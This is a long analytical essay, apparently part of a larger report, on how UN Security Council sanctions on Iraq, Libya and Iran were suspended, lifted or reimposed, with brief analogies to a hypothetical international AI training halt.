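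The states that wanted to lift the embargo had financial interests in Iraq. Iraq owed Russia large debts, and both Russia and France were discussing new oil fields with the Iraqi government. From late 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell some oil to pay for civilian supplies, and the government chose the buyers and suppliers. Pickering told ADST that Saddam used these contracts to buy influence and that much of the business went to France and Russia. So the United States and Britain could use their vetoes to prolong the sanctions for a reason outside paragraph 22, and Iraq was offering commercial rewards to members who might help end them before the inspectors were satisfied.

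In February 1998 Iraq reached a new agreement with the UN on inspectors' access. American officials said they would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*. A State Department spokesman mentioned 600 Kuwaitis still missing and said the end of sanctions was "a long way off". Paragraph 30 of Resolution 687 did require Iraq to help trace missing people, but this was not one of the disarmament steps that would end the export ban.

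Iraq stopped all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998. In December the inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed the country. The attack damaged trust in UNSCOM as the certifier and relations within the Council. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official investigation of its role in Iraq, recounts the later debate over how to restart inspections. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian ambassador, complained that a "biased and tendentious" UNSCOM report had provoked the bombing. He also accused unnamed Council members of blocking a Russian proposal in April 1999 so that they could keep using the sanctions for "unilateral goals" beyond the UN's decisions.

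### A suspension that needed renewing

The Council tried again in December 1999 with Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, and offered to suspend, but not lift, the sanctions on civilian trade. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq first had to cooperate "in all respects" with UNMOVIC and the IAEA for 120 days after the strengthened monitoring system was fully working. After that, the Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days and could renew the suspension.

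Making the suspension temporary and renewable made relief easier to grant in one respect, because a member could agree to it without giving up the sanctions for good. But a permanent member that disliked the suspension could have brought the sanctions back by refusing to renew it. Iraq would have needed the Council's consent to start the suspension and again every 120 days. Foreign companies would have had good reason to hesitate before investing in an oil field on those terms. In later sanctions, the Council began putting time limits on the restrictions rather than on the relief.

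China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Alain Dejammet, the French ambassador, objected that Iraq was being asked to readmit inspectors without knowing what would follow the suspension of sanctions, and that it was unclear how the Council would decide when to suspend them. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the American representative, Peter Burleigh, said that if Iraq completed the remaining tasks, the Council, "including the United States", could decide whether to recognise this by suspending sanctions. He thought compliance "highly unlikely" under Saddam. He also wanted the Council to settle the financial controls before any suspension, which gave its members another matter to agree on first.

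The Russians had at least removed the phrase "full co-operation" from the draft. Lavrov considered it dangerous because governments had used a lack of full cooperation as a pretext. It is unclear how much this gained them, since the final text required cooperation "in all respects". Iraq had rejected the resolution before the vote. Peter van Walsum, the Dutch ambassador, pointed out that Iraq seemed willing to cooperate only if the Council lifted the sanctions unconditionally, which no member was prepared to do.

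### Lifting the sanctions without certified disarmament

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam. On 22 May the Council adopted Resolution 1483 by fourteen votes to none, with Syria absent, and lifted the trade and economic sanctions. PBS NewsHour's *U.N. Lifts Sanctions on Iraq, Backs Coalition Control* (2003) noted that the Council did this before inspectors had certified that Iraq had no banned weapons. The restrictions on those weapons remained. The broad embargo therefore ended without the certified disarmament that paragraph 22 required. It ended after a change of government, which the resolutions had never made a condition.

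The vote also reversed the bargaining positions of the permanent members. France and Russia had spent years trying to ease the embargo and had then opposed the war. Now Washington wanted the embargo lifted so that Iraq could sell oil to pay for reconstruction, and either France or Russia could have kept it in force with a veto. The first American draft went through more than 90 changes in two weeks, and the UN gained a larger part in forming the next Iraqi government. Germany, which also opposed the war but had no veto, said that the Council had achieved "substantial improvements". This does not prove that France or Russia threatened to block the resolution, but it fits the pattern in which a state gets a concession in return for ending a restriction, without any delay that outsiders can see.

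### Did the demand stop Iraq from complying?

Critics of American policy argued that Saddam had no reason to disarm if sanctions would stay in place anyway. A Clinton-era MERIP article claimed that the demand for his removal gave Baghdad "only a negative incentive" and effectively guaranteed that it would not comply. Others believed Iraq never intended to comply, whatever Washington said.

An example with invented numbers shows where the critics and their opponents disagree. Suppose ending the sanctions is worth 100 to Saddam, and he would lose 30 by disarming and disclosing everything. If nothing else mattered, he would comply only when the value of ending the sanctions, multiplied by the chance that the Council would lift them if he complied, was greater than his loss. With an even chance of relief, complying is worth 50, so he should do it. If an announced veto cuts the chance to 10%,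 complying is worth only 10 and he should refuse. But if he would lose 120, because he thinks the weapons protect him from his enemies, he should refuse even if relief is certain. The critics blame the low chance of relief, while their opponents blame how much he stood to lose by complying.

Threats of force also influenced Iraq. For several months in 1991 Pickering delivered American warnings through Iraq's ambassador in New York, and he remembers that Iraq usually replied within 48 hours that it would comply. A threat of bombing can produce compliance even when *p* is zero, although the compliance may last only as long as the threat is believable.

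The dates support the view that Iraq was not complying anyway. Iraq left its biological weapons programme out of its first weapons declaration, which was due on 18 April 1991, three weeks before Haass's speech. Major revelations about the programme came only after Hussein Kamil, who had directed much of the concealment, defected in 1995. The public demand for Saddam's removal came too late to explain the first omission, though he may well have assumed by April 1991 that Washington wanted him gone. Early in 1993 Iraq was still refusing to accept long-term monitoring or provide a list of its foreign arms suppliers. The Washington Institute's *Iraq* suggested that Saddam hoped to get the sanctions lifted by stalling, without complying in full.

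Iraq's conduct after the softening of March 1993 gives the critics some support. Late that year it stopped discussing limited oil sales and began to seek a full end to the sanctions. By September 1994 the monitoring system it had resisted was in place, and in November Iraq recognised Kuwait's borders. Graham-Brown linked the recognition to active Russian diplomacy, while Albright credited Clinton's military response after Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait in October. Both may have contributed, so it is hard to know how much the hope of relief achieved by itself. Iraq was also hiding its biological weapons work throughout this period.

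Albright's speech cannot have started the obstruction of the late 1990s either, since Iraq had already refused full cooperation through 1996, but it may have made the obstruction worse. Clinton later reported that in autumn 1997 Iraq removed UNSCOM's cameras and hid equipment with both civilian and military uses. By the time Iraq ended cooperation in 1998, its leaders had heard the Americans rule out sanctions relief in return for disarmament alone, both before and after the February agreement.

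In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. So on weapons, Iraq had come much closer to meeting paragraph 22 than its opponents knew. But the group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capability once the sanctions were gone, mainly because he feared Iran. Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, it could not easily prove that they no longer existed. As late as 1997 Ekeus thought it highly likely that Iraq still had an operational missile force. If a state has lied about dangerous items for years, a certifier may be unable to issue a favourable report even when the items are gone.

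The Iraq Inquiry's account of the December 1999 debate shows that sanctions relief faced two obstacles at once. Iraq rejected the offer of a suspension before anyone could test whether the United States would honour it, and the United States made clear that it would decide for itself whether Iraq had earned one. Either obstacle was enough to keep the sanctions in force, so the outcome does not show what would have happened if Washington had sincerely promised relief for disarmament. The demand for Saddam's removal probably gave Iraq less reason to cooperate, especially after 1997, but it did not cause the concealment that began in April 1991.

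## Libya, 1992 to 2003: automatic suspension followed by a delayed lifting

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Nine months later another bomb destroyed UTA flight 772, a French airliner, over Niger and killed about 170. The American, British and French governments held Libya responsible, and in 1992 the Security Council imposed sanctions because Libya would not cooperate with the investigations. As with Iraq, any permanent member could veto a decision to end them. But in 1998 the Council agreed to suspend the sanctions without another vote once the Secretary-General reported that Libya had met certain conditions. The suspension began within hours of Libya handing over two suspects in April 1999. The Council still had to vote to lift the sanctions permanently, and did so four years and five months later, in September 2003.

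### What the three governments asked for

Resolution 731 of January 1992 urged Libya to meet requests from France, Britain and the United States. Two months later, resolution 748 made compliance compulsory and restricted air travel and arms sales. In November 1993, resolution 883 added financial sanctions that exempted Libya's oil revenue.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1999) lists the demands that France, Britain and the United States made of Libya. France asked for evidence, access to witnesses, and permission for Libyan officials to answer the French investigating magistrate. Britain and the United States asked Libya to surrender the Pan Am suspects for trial, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose what it knew and pay "appropriate compensation". All three told Libya to give up terrorism. France did not ask for compensation, which became important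 in 2003.

### African states stop complying

Libya refused to send the suspects to Britain or the United States. In 1994 it proposed that a Scottish court try them in The Hague, but the two governments called this a "nonstarter", according to Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005). Their original request had not named a court.

In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity (OAU), to which most African states belonged, decided that its members would stop observing the sanctions in September unless Britain and the United States agreed by July to a trial in a neutral country. Members would ignore the sanctions immediately for religious obligations, humanitarian emergencies and OAU business. Libya's ambassador, Dorda (1998), forwarded the decision to the Council in *Letter dated 10 June 1998 from the Permanent Representative*. In the decision, the African leaders argued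 that the sanctions violated the UN Charter and had caused heavy losses in Libya and other African countries.

Some leaders flew to Libya before September. MEES's *Libya Urges Arabs To Defy Embargo* (1998) reported that the president of Burkina Faso flew to Tripoli on 20 July, apparently without the sanctions committee's permission. On 24 August Britain and the United States proposed a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands, close to what Libya had suggested in 1994. Planes from at least six African countries still flew to Libya in September.

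Hurd argues that Britain and the United States gave way because they feared more defections. The flights carried no significant banned cargo, but if states openly ignored the Council's sanctions, its authority would suffer in other disputes too. Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, later said he had realised the sanctions would lose all legitimacy unless somebody found a way forward. The Lockerbie Case's 2015 blog post *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* also credits the OAU decision and similar ones by other international organisations.

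Another explanation is that sanctions tend to erode over time, as Richard Haass, the former adviser to President George H. W. Bush, argued in 1998. Hurd agrees that the growing difficulty of maintaining them was decisive, but thinks Libya added to it by giving other governments a respectable legal argument for defecting. The two governments also expected victims' families to call for more flexibility around the bombing's tenth anniversary that December. Some defectors may have had motives besides principle, since Libya had reportedly paid the Gambia's overdue UN contributions. The timing suggests that the OAU's threat mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from these other pressures.

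If governments believe that a restriction will never end, some may stop observing it, which leaves a blocking state with less leverage. This is a risky check on unrelated demands, because states that tire of a restriction may abandon it even when the danger remains. A few unauthorised flights to Tripoli did little harm, but a state that lost patience with an AI halt might secretly resume training.

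### Suspension without a vote

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 1192 on 27 August 1998 (*Security Council resolution 1192 (1998) on Lockerbie case*, 1998). It created a quick route to suspending the sanctions and kept the existing rule for lifting them fully.

| | Suspension | Full lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Resolution 1192, paragraph 8 | Resolution 883, paragraph 16 |
| What Libya had to do | Deliver the two suspects for trial and satisfy the French judicial authorities about UTA 772 | Comply fully with resolutions 731 and 748 |
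| Secretary-General's report | Suspended the sanctions immediately | Informed the Council about compliance, within 90 days of the suspension |
| New Council vote | Not needed | Needed |
| Could a permanent member veto it? | No | Yes |

The suspects reached the Netherlands on 5 April 1999. Annan reported this to the Council, and the suspension took effect at 2 p.m. New York time that day. Groups of African, Islamic and non-aligned states welcomed the result but said the Council should also have passed a resolution to put the suspension on a sound legal basis. Any permanent member could have vetoed such a resolution.

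France had some control over the suspension. Annan could hardly have reported that the French judicial authorities were satisfied if France had told him otherwise, so France could have delayed the suspension without casting a vote. Any trigger that depends on satisfying one state gives that state a chance to bargain. France chose not to delay the suspension, and in October 1998, almost six months before the suspects arrived, it told Annan that he could report its condition as met.

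The suspension had no expiry date, unlike the one the Council offered Iraq that December, so a permanent member that blocked the final lifting could not bring the sanctions back. That greatly reduced the harm a blocking state could do to Libya.

### Why the lifting took until 2003

The written conditions themselves caused much of the delay. In his report of 30 June 1999, Annan concluded that Libya had met France's requests. He could not say the same of the British and American requests, because many depended on the Pan Am trial, which the court had just postponed for six months. Libya had promised to cooperate and to pay compensation if the court found the suspects guilty. Annan thought it would be wrong to expect Libya to accept responsibility and pay before the trial ended. The court eventually convicted one of the two suspects, Abdel Basset al-Megrahi.

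In August 2003 Libya and the families' lawyers signed an agreement to put $2.7 billion into an escrow account, where a third party holds money until the agreed conditions are met. This was enough to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 victims. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Abstains as U.N. Lifts Libya Sanctions* (2003) gives the schedule:

| Event | Payment per victim |
|---|---|
| The UN lifts its sanctions | $4 million |
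| The United States lifts its own sanctions | $4 million |
| The United States removes Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism | $2 million |

If the United States did not lift its sanctions within eight months, each family would receive $5 million in total, and Libya could take back the other $1.35 billion.

The UN's written conditions for ending its sanctions included compensation but not changes to American sanctions. Libya therefore used a payment it owed under the UN's conditions to seek relief from the American sanctions. James Cunningham, the American representative, complained that this was "clearly outside the scope of the United Nations requirements", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Lifts Sanctions Imposed on Libya After Terrorist Bombings* (2003). Libya was practising linkage too, even though it was the state under sanctions, and the payment schedule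 gave the victims' families a financial reason to want the American sanctions lifted.

On 15 August Libya told the Council that it accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials. The same day, the United States announced that it would not oppose lifting the UN sanctions. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2003) explained that this would allow the families' settlement to go ahead.

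### France threatens a veto

The families of the UTA victims had received far less. Under a 1999 agreement they shared $33 million, or about $194,000 each, according to an Associated Press report in the Michigan Daily. When the French government learned of the Pan Am settlement, it wanted more for the UTA families.

On 13 August 2003 the French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, spoke separately by phone with his British and American counterparts. American officials told reporters that he had threatened to veto the lifting of sanctions unless Libya paid the UTA families more, the Taipei Times (2003) reported. One accused France of holding the Pan Am deal "hostage". France's foreign ministry would not discuss a veto but said publicly that both groups of families should receive the same amount. Libya's foreign minister called the French position blackmail, according to Arab News' *Paris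 Threatens to Veto Lockerbie Deal* (2003). The article also reported an American accusation that France was being hypocritical, because it had accepted the smaller settlement and had previously called for a permanent end to the sanctions.

The threat mattered even though the sanctions had been suspended for more than four years. Libya wanted a formal end to its isolation, and a veto would have delayed payments to the Pan Am families, who had no say over what Libya paid the UTA families. The Pan Am families' governments therefore had reason to want a quick settlement between France and Libya.

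The Council planned to vote on 9 September. Minutes before the vote, France again threatened a veto, according to Arab News' *French Pressure Holds Up Vote On Lockerbie Sanctions* (2003), and the members unanimously agreed to wait three days. Representatives of the UTA families signed a deal in Tripoli on the night of 10 September, and France dropped its threat. Ganley reported in *France Lifts Veto Threat After UTA Deal* (2003) that nobody had announced an amount and that it was unclear whether the two sides had agreed on one.

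On 12 September the Council adopted resolution 1506 by thirteen votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining. It lifted the sanctions immediately, dissolved the sanctions committee and removed the dispute from the Council's agenda.

France gave up its veto before it knew how much Libya would pay. It had considered blocking the vote for longer but decided this would be counterproductive, according to Zawya (2004). Libyan negotiators kept negotiating over the amount until after Christmas. The final agreement, signed on 9 January 2004, was for $170 million, or $1 million for each victim. This was about five times the earlier amount per victim but only a tenth of the maximum for Pan Am. Libya still wanted normal relations with France, which may be why it paid even after France could no longer block the lifting.

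France's threat probably delayed the lifting by no more than a month. In mid-August, American officials had expected Libya's letter to allow a vote as early as the following week. The rest of the 53 months between suspension and lifting were spent mainly on the trial and the negotiations over responsibility and compensation for Pan Am 103, all of which concerned written conditions.

### Was France's demand unrelated?

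France's demand for a larger payment was unrelated by the definition used here, although it was much closer to the purpose of the sanctions than a demand about trade would have been, because the UTA bombing was one of the reasons for them. Compensation was on the British and American list of requests but not on the French one. France had also told Annan in 1999 that Libya had, "on the whole", satisfied its requests, and that Libya's recent conduct indicated it had renounced terrorism. A larger payment for a bombing in 1989 would not have made another attack less likely.

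France could reply that compensation had long been part of its dispute with Libya. Muammar Qaddafi, the Libyan leader, had promised President Jacques Chirac in 1996 to compensate the victims. In 1999 France told Annan that it expected Libya to meet its obligations under a French court judgment. But Libya paid the $33 million after that judgment. In 2003 France was asking for parity with a settlement that others had negotiated four years after that payment.

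The demand may nevertheless have been fair, since it is hard to justify paying one family up to fifty times as much as another because the bomb was on a different airline. But even a fair demand can delay the end of a restriction whose written conditions have been met. Pakistan's representative said he understood the French position but thought other UN bodies should deal with compensation. Russia's representative criticised the delay and argued that sanctions must end as soon as the sanctioned state has met the Council's requirements.

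Germany had a similar grievance but no veto. It wanted compensation for victims of the 1986 bombing of the La Belle nightclub in Berlin, which killed three people and injured more than 200. Germany voted to lift the sanctions and called on Libya to reach a settlement. France and Britain supported the call, but no country delayed the vote over the issue.

### American demands outside the Council

The United States had wider complaints than France. Cunningham told the Council that his government objected to Libya's human rights record, rejection of democracy, conduct in Africa and past involvement in terrorism, and above all its pursuit of weapons of mass destruction. American officials had used similar complaints to justify keeping the UN sanctions on Iraq. This time the United States abstained and kept its own sanctions. Blocking the UN decision would have delayed payments to American families,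 and Washington could press its other demands through its national sanctions.

In December 2003 Libya promised to give up its weapons programmes. President George W. Bush credited the example of the Iraq war, while Hurd emphasises Libya's desire for normal relations with the West. Bush ended the American trade sanctions in September 2004, days before a deadline after which Libya had threatened to cancel $1.3 billion in payments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Ends Libya Sanctions*. Libya remained on the terrorism list, and the last $2 million per victim left the escrow account in February 2005. The United States later took Libya off the list, but the Los Angeles Times' *Washington settles American suits against Libya* reported in August 2008 that Libya was still withholding the final $2 million per victim.

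## Iran, 2015 to 2026: relief granted on a technical finding, then tied to wider demands

The Security Council allowed sanctions on Libya to be suspended on the basis of a report, but required a vote to lift them. In 2015 it went further with Iran, agreeing that the sanctions it had imposed over Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010 would end once inspectors reported that Iran had taken certain steps. They ended in January 2016 without another vote, so no permanent member could hold out for something more. But the Council had also given each state that negotiated with Iran a way to bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used it in September 2025, seven years after the United States left the deal.

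### Relief without a vote

Iran agreed the nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), on 14 July 2015 with the UN Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. It promised to cut the number of centrifuges it used to enrich uranium by two thirds and to give up 98% of its enriched uranium. A large enriched stockpile shortens the time a state would need to build a bomb, because uranium enriched to the few per cent that most power stations use can be enriched further to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Six days after the agreement, the Council unanimously endorsed it in resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

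Under paragraph 7 of Resolution 2231, the earlier sanctions ended when the director general of the IAEA reported that inspectors had verified the listed steps. He did so on 16 January 2016, which the United Nations (2018) calls Implementation Day. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, Galbraith (2015) uses the term "trigger termination" for a clause that lets someone outside the Council end a measure. The resolution kept some restrictions on arms sales for five years and on missile technology for eight.

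The United States had other complaints against Iran, but it did not make UN relief depend on them. Samantha Power, the American ambassador, told the Council that the United States would keep its own sanctions because of Iran's support for terrorism, its conduct in the region and its human rights record. She also called on Iran to release detained Americans. Germany's representative thought the deal could help Iran improve civil liberties and address its neighbours' security concerns, but did not present these improvements as conditions.

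American diplomats negotiated over the detainees separately. Iran released four of them on Implementation Day, and the United States granted clemency to seven Iranians. The State Department later acknowledged that it had held back $400 million, which it owed Iran over an old arms contract, until the prisoners had left. The two governments linked money to prisoners but kept that bargain separate from the inspectors' report.

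### How snapback works

The negotiators also had to plan for Iran breaking the deal after the sanctions ended. New sanctions would have needed nine votes in the Security Council and no veto, and Russia or China might have vetoed them. Western governments therefore insisted on snapback, a procedure that restores lifted sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

Any state in the deal can start snapback by notifying the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments. The old sanctions then return unless the Council adopts a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, so a complaining state with a veto can ensure that the sanctions return. Germany could also complain, but it would need other members to defeat the resolution. Under the deal, a complaining state is supposed to go through a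 separate dispute procedure first, which can take 35 days, so Galbraith counts at least 65 days between the first complaint and the return of sanctions.

Snapback let a permanent member use its veto to restore sanctions that had already ended, whereas in Iraq's case a permanent member could use its veto to keep existing sanctions in force. The member invoking snapback did not have to prove to anyone that Iran had broken the deal. Its complaint had to concern the deal's commitments, so missiles and prisoners could not be formal grounds, but a state could still privately ask for something else in return for not complaining.

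### Twelve demands after the relief

American relief did not depend on the IAEA in the same way. Congress had passed the main oil and banking sanctions, and the president suspended them with waivers that lapsed after a few months unless he renewed them. Trump could therefore end the relief without asking Congress or the Council. In January 2018 he said he would stop renewing the waivers unless European governments helped him change the deal, partly by adding limits on long-range missiles. He announced on 8 May that the United States was leaving the deal.

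Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments at the time, according to IAEA reports from February and May 2018 that the United Nations cited. Iran had slightly exceeded its limit for heavy water, which some reactors use, twice in 2016, but had corrected this both times.

On 21 May the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, set out twelve demands in a speech at the Heritage Foundation. In return, he offered to end the main American sanctions and restore diplomatic relations.

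| Subject | Number of demands | Do they concern nuclear activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Past weapons work, enrichment and inspectors' access | 3 | Yes |
| Ballistic missiles | 1 | Partly |
| Detained citizens of the United States and its allies | 1 | No |
| Armed groups and Iranian forces abroad | 6 | No |
| Threats to neighbours, shipping and computer networks | 1 | No |

Even the nuclear demands went beyond the deal, which allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%. Pompeo wanted it to stop enriching altogether. The missile demand had some connection to the nuclear danger, since a state needs a way to deliver a warhead, and Pompeo specifically mentioned nuclear-capable missiles. The demands to release prisoners and withdraw forces from Syria were unrelated to that danger, however serious the conduct behind them, and meeting them would not have changed anything in the IAEA's reports.

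American sanctions could also cut foreign companies off from American banks and customers. Most large European companies left Iran, even though their governments still supported the deal and the UN sanctions remained lifted. The United States could thus undo much of the relief without using its seat on the Council. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to break them in stages. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

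The United States also tried to restore the UN sanctions in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that its withdrawal had affected only a "non-binding political arrangement" and that resolution 2231 still gave it a fixed right to start snapback (United Nations, 2020). Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected. Washington declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021. The drafters had not stated clearly whether a state that left would lose this power. An AI halt agreement with a similar procedure could cause the same dispute if a state left and then claimed the right to reimpose the halt on the others.

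### The Vienna talks and Russia's demand

In April 2021 the Biden administration began indirect talks in Vienna to bring the United States back into the deal and Iran back within its limits. By March 2022 diplomats had nearly finished the text. One of the main remaining disputes was over the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces that supports armed groups abroad. Trump had put it on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations in 2019, and Iran wanted Biden to take it off.

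Biden's officials replied that Iran would have to address American concerns outside the 2015 deal if it wanted more relief than the deal provided. Biden decided to keep the IRGC on the list. American officials said in August 2022 that Iran had dropped its demand to remove the IRGC, but by then the parties had lost several months.

Taking the IRGC off the list would not have reduced the number of Iran's centrifuges. But Iran could reasonably answer that restoring the deal should include reversing the listing, because Trump had added it as part of the pressure campaign that followed his withdrawal. In 2019 his government had also used counter-terrorism powers to impose sanctions on Iran's central bank, which had benefited from relief under the deal. If a state can reimpose a restriction on different legal grounds, the two sides will probably disagree later about which restrictions the original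 agreement requires it to lift.

Russia made its own demand on 5 March 2022, nine days after it invaded Ukraine. Sergey Lavrov, by then foreign minister, asked for written American guarantees that sanctions over Ukraine would not affect Russia's trade, investment and military cooperation with Iran. Russia was a party to the 2015 deal and was expected to take Iran's surplus enriched uranium, so the other parties could not easily go ahead without it. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called the sanctions over Ukraine irrelevant to the deal.

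On 11 March the European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, announced a pause in the talks and blamed external factors. Lavrov said four days later that Russia had received written guarantees. American officials said only that they would not sanction Russian work on nuclear projects covered by the deal.

Part of Russia's demand was related to the nuclear danger, because the uranium might have stayed in Iran if American sanctions had prevented Russia from collecting it. The rest concerned arms sales and general trade, which were unrelated to that danger. Washington's answer covered only the nuclear projects, and Russia accepted it, at least publicly. In 2015 Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, had hoped that the experience of the Iran deal would remain "undiluted by ideological or geopolitical considerations".

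The talks did not recover. Iran wanted a guarantee that a later US president would not leave the deal again, which Biden could not give. It also wanted the IAEA to close an inquiry into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The second demand did concern nuclear activity, but agreeing to it would have meant bargaining over what the certifier could investigate.

The two governments made a smaller deal in September 2023. They exchanged five prisoners each, and the United States allowed $6 billion of Iranian money to move from South Korea to Qatar for humanitarian purchases. The following month, the United States and Qatar reportedly agreed to withhold the money because of a separate crisis, Hamas's attack on Israel, even though Iran had already released the prisoners.

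### Europe restores the UN sanctions

New talks between Washington and Tehran began in April 2025 and focused on enrichment. They stopped in June, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

Britain, France and Germany would lose the power to start snapback when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. They offered to extend that deadline by up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The first two conditions were clearly related to the nuclear danger. The talks were less clearly necessary, since inspectors could have checked the stockpile without them, but the Europeans wanted them to produce new nuclear limits. They did not ask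 Iran to release prisoners or stop supplying drones to Russia, though they had complained about both issues.

The three governments notified the Council on 28 August. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections might resume, but the three governments did not think this was enough. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for it, nine members voted against, and two abstained.

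A week later the Council rejected, by the same margin, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return of sanctions until 18 April 2026. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) notes that the draft also urged every party to the deal to resume nuclear talks immediately. Neither text received the nine votes it needed, so no veto was needed to defeat them. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September.

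Russia and China called the procedure invalid, arguing that the three governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not properly used its dispute procedure. A document circulated at the United Nations (2025) also alleged a "material breach" of resolution 2231 and argued that states had to exhaust the dispute procedure before sanctions could return. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had stayed in breach. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared that resolution 2231 had expired and the UN sanctions with it, while the three European governments said that the sanctions remained in force.

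Snapback had been designed to work even if Russia and China disagreed, and formally it did, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions. China was buying most of Iran's oil exports, so its refusal to recognise the sanctions mattered more than most other states' would have. Iran stopped treating the Cairo agreement as binding, so the complaint did not bring the inspectors back either.

### From sanctions talks to a war settlement

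The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire began in April, but the first peace talks in Islamabad failed and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a fourteen-point memorandum, which was meant to start 60 days of talks on a final deal. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, contains the memorandum's text.

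The memorandum tied nuclear steps to a much larger settlement. The United States would end its blockade, issue waivers for Iranian oil exports, release frozen funds and work with regional partners on a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion. It would also end all sanctions on a schedule to be negotiated. Iran would allow free commercial passage through the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days, keep its nuclear programme as it was and agree on how to deal with its enriched uranium, at minimum by diluting it under IAEA supervision. The text does not mention missiles or detainees, which were both among Pompeo's twelve demands.

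Under point 13, talks on the remaining issues would start only after the parties had begun to end the fighting, lift the blockade, reopen the strait, waive oil sanctions and release the funds. They would therefore discuss the hardest nuclear questions after much of Iran's economic relief. A senior American official nevertheless described the arrangement as a dial, with Iran getting more relief if it behaved better.

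On 22 June the United States waived oil sanctions for 60 days, according to Gulf Times' *After first talks US waives oil sanctions against Iran* (2026). Negotiators in Switzerland then agreed to form four working groups, on sanctions, nuclear issues, economic development and implementation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran, US Conclude Technical Talks; Four Working Groups to Be Formed* (2026). This separated the nuclear talks from the others, but one dispute could still stop them all. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July because of Iranian attacks on commercial ships in the strait, not because of the IAEA or anything in the nuclear working group.

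The memorandum also committed the United States to ending the UN sanctions, which only the Security Council can do. Snapback had restored the old sanctions and ended paragraph 7 of resolution 2231, the clause under which they had been lifted on receipt of an IAEA report. For governments that accept snapback as valid, lifting the sanctions again would take a new resolution, which Britain or France could veto. Neither took part in the June talks, and France had already threatened a veto over Libya to get more money for the UTA families.

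Qatar and Pakistan kept mediating, but by late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the memorandum on its original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). By November the two sides mainly disagreed over who should move first. The table combines the terms of the memorandum with the positions reported in Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026).

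| Demand | Made by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable nuclear commitments from the start | United States | Nuclear activity |
| Dilution of highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision | United States | Nuclear activity |
| Inspectors' return before, not after, other disputes are settled | European governments | Nuclear activity |
| Reopening of the Strait of Hormuz | United States | Shipping |
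| Recognised role in managing the strait | Iran | Shipping |
| End of the naval blockade | Iran | War |
| End of hostilities on all fronts | Iran | War |
| Release of frozen assets and restored oil sales | Iran | Sanctions relief |

American demands were now more closely tied to nuclear activity than Pompeo's had been. A US official told The Jerusalem Post that Trump might soften sanctions in return for nuclear progress, and that there would be no deal without such progress (*Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*). Most of the wider demands now came from Iran. Some concerned the war and the blockade, which did not exist when the UN first imposed sanctions, so it would be odd to expect Iran to leave them out of a peace settlement. But its demand for a role in managing the strait has little to do with its nuclear programme or the sanctions on it.

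European officials suggested to Reuters that Iran and the United States might make concessions to the Gulf states instead of to each other, so that Iran could present the terms as regional rather than American. Adding parties and subjects could make a deal easier to reach, as supporters of issue linkage would expect, but it would also give more governments a reason to delay relief.

As of 4 December 2026, no direct talks were planned. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before any meeting, and that American officials refused to make concessions to get one. Trump had said he would not decide his next steps before the new year.

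### Should the price have changed?

Supporters of the 2018 withdrawal argued that the deal addressed only one of the threats from Iran. It placed no lasting limits on missiles and did nothing about Hezbollah and other armed groups. Many of its nuclear limits would expire by 2031, while the relief gave Iran's government money it could spend on weapons. Waiting for those limits to expire before raising the other threats might have left Washington with less leverage.

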